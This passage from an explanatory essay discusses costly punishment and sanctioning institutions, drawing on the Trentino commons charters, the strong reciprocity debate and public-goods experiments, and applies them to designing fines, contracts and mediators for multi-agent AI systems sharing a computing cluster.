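Villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, wrote charters to protect their common pastures, and the charters lasted until Napoleon abolished them. Guards could fine offenders and keep a third of the money, and a local court settled disputes. If punishing costs the punisher c = 1 and the fine is e = 3, a third of the fine exactly covers the cost. A larger share would make it profitable to fine people, including the innocent, so a scheme like this needs something like the court.

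Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson, in a reply published alongside Guala's article, defended strong reciprocity, the theory that people reward cooperation and punish defection even at a net loss to themselves. They wrote that their theory had never required punishment to be uncoordinated or very burdensome to the punisher, and they agreed that the more burdensome forms are usually collective. But they denied that the burden is always small when people punish collectively. In two recorded cases among Aranda foragers in Australia, relatives of an executed offender killed the young men who had carried out the sentence.

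Gächter replied that effective punishment should be rare, because the threat deters most offences. In the 50-round games from the previous section, which he helped run, players used 14.2% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1% in the second. In the second half they contributed an average of 17.6 tokens out of 20, compared with 6.4 in groups without fines. Casari, whose research on the Trentino charters Guala relies on, pointed out that private punishment continues in the same region, where two people apparently cut 1,800 young grapevines overnight.

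In his response, *Strong reciprocity is real* (2012), Guala accepted that people have these motives but maintained that nobody had shown that uncoordinated costly punishment sustains cooperation in the field. Gächter is right that rarity alone proves little, but he does not supply the missing field evidence. In the best examples on both sides, the group makes a decision before anyone punishes.

A designer can require several agents to agree before a fine takes effect. Guala cites an experiment by Casari and Luini in which people cooperated more when punishment needed a coalition's support, partly because this reduced revenge and the punishment of cooperators.

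### Choosing to live under sanctions

People will also accept peer sanctions voluntarily. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran the human version of the two-group game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later gave to language models. Only 37% of the 84 players chose the sanctioning group at first, but 93% did in the last of the 30 rounds. Its members then contributed 19.3 tokens out of 20, compared with 3.2 in the other group, and earned more.

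Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more by then. Members of the sanctioning group earned less at first in every city, and in Valencia their lead became clear only after round 10.

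Henrich (2006), in a commentary on the original study, describes how sanctioning can spread when people copy successful individuals, many of whom succeed because their group cooperates. Early losses could prevent this among software agents, because an agent that picks its group by recent reward might leave before the sanctions bring any benefit. Participants could also choose only between a group with sanctions and one without, so these experiments do not show that people would prefer peer fines to a contract or a court.

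The rules around a sanction may matter as much as the sanction itself. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that individually well-aligned agents can still do harm as a group, so researchers should test models together with the institutions they operate in. It also argues that these institutions should make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible.

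An interpretable fine would state what the agent did and which rule it broke. De Jong and Tuyls's fines are proportional on average, but their model has no way to correct a mistaken one. A designer could hold each fine in a separate account for a few rounds and return it if a review finds that the agent broke no rule. Legitimacy is harder to program, though agents that chose to join a sanctioning group have at least accepted its rules.

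### What each option requires

| Option | Identity | Observation | Enforceable payments | Trusted third party | Consent by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Partners recognise each other | Own partners' actions | No | No | No |
| Reputation records | Lasts across the whole system | Actions towards everyone | No | To keep the records, unless agents share reports | No |
| Contracts | Lasts until payment | Every action that triggers a payment | Yes | To enforce payment | Yes, from every party |
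| Mediator | Lasts for one game | Who has delegated | No | To act for the agents | Yes, from those who delegate |
| Peer fines | Lasts until the fine | Others' contributions | Deductions only | To enforce deductions | No |
| Central enforcer | Lasts until the penalty | Everyone's contributions | Deductions only | The enforcer itself | No, if it controls access |

Peer fines need less agreement than contracts but almost as much enforcement, because a system that can deduct a fine from one agent can usually transfer the same amount to another. Contracts are therefore normally better when the agents can specify in advance what counts as defecting and all of them will sign. Fines are better when an outsider refuses to sign, or when agents can recognise harm only once they see it. Compensation also gives agents a reason to accuse others falsely, unlike a fine that leaves the punisher worse off.

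### A shared computing cluster

Suppose the twenty companies' server becomes a cluster open to agents from any owner, with twenty using it at a time. Contributing still means holding back non-urgent jobs. With an endowment of 1 and r = 3, each agent earns 2 if they all hold back, but an agent can gain a further 0.85 by sending all its jobs.

If the cluster has an operator, its scheduler can already measure and limit each agent's usage, so a quota may be all the designer needs. But the scheduler can't determine which jobs are urgent, and an agent could label all its jobs urgent.

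A contract avoids this problem. Each owner leaves a deposit on entry, and an agent that sends everything at a busy time pays each of the other nineteen 0.15, which is exactly what each of them loses. The total of 2.85 is far more than the 0.85 the agent normally gains by doing so. An agent with an unusually valuable job can still send it and compensate the others. If the nineteen imposed the same 2.85 through peer fines, at c = 1 for every e = 3, they would spend another 0.95, and the group would lose 3.8.

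The operator may be able to make signing the contract a condition of entry. If not, the designer has to decide how many owners must sign before the contract takes effect. If all twenty must sign, nobody can gain by refusing, but one stubborn owner can block the rest. If eighteen are enough, the eighteen who sign and hold back earn 1.7 each, while the two who stay out can earn 2.7. The designer has to make the same choice when setting a mediator's rules.

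Deposits and records should be tied to owners, not programs, since an owner could otherwise escape a bad record by restarting its program under a new name. Tewolde and colleagues also warn about collusion. Several owners could sign a private contract to crowd everyone else out, so the designer should measure total reward across all users, not just the signatories.

Peer sanctions are still useful for behaviour that the scheduler can't detect, such as sending a partner false data. The partner can stop dealing with the sender without anyone's consent. For a harsher penalty, the designer could let three agents jointly request a fine from the owner's deposit, with a right of appeal to the operator.

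A cluster that several owners assemble from their own machines may have no operator that they all trust. Unless the owners can agree on software to hold deposits, they cannot enforce contracts or fines. Without that software, their agents have to rely on repeated dealings, records of past behaviour and refusing to deal with exploiters.
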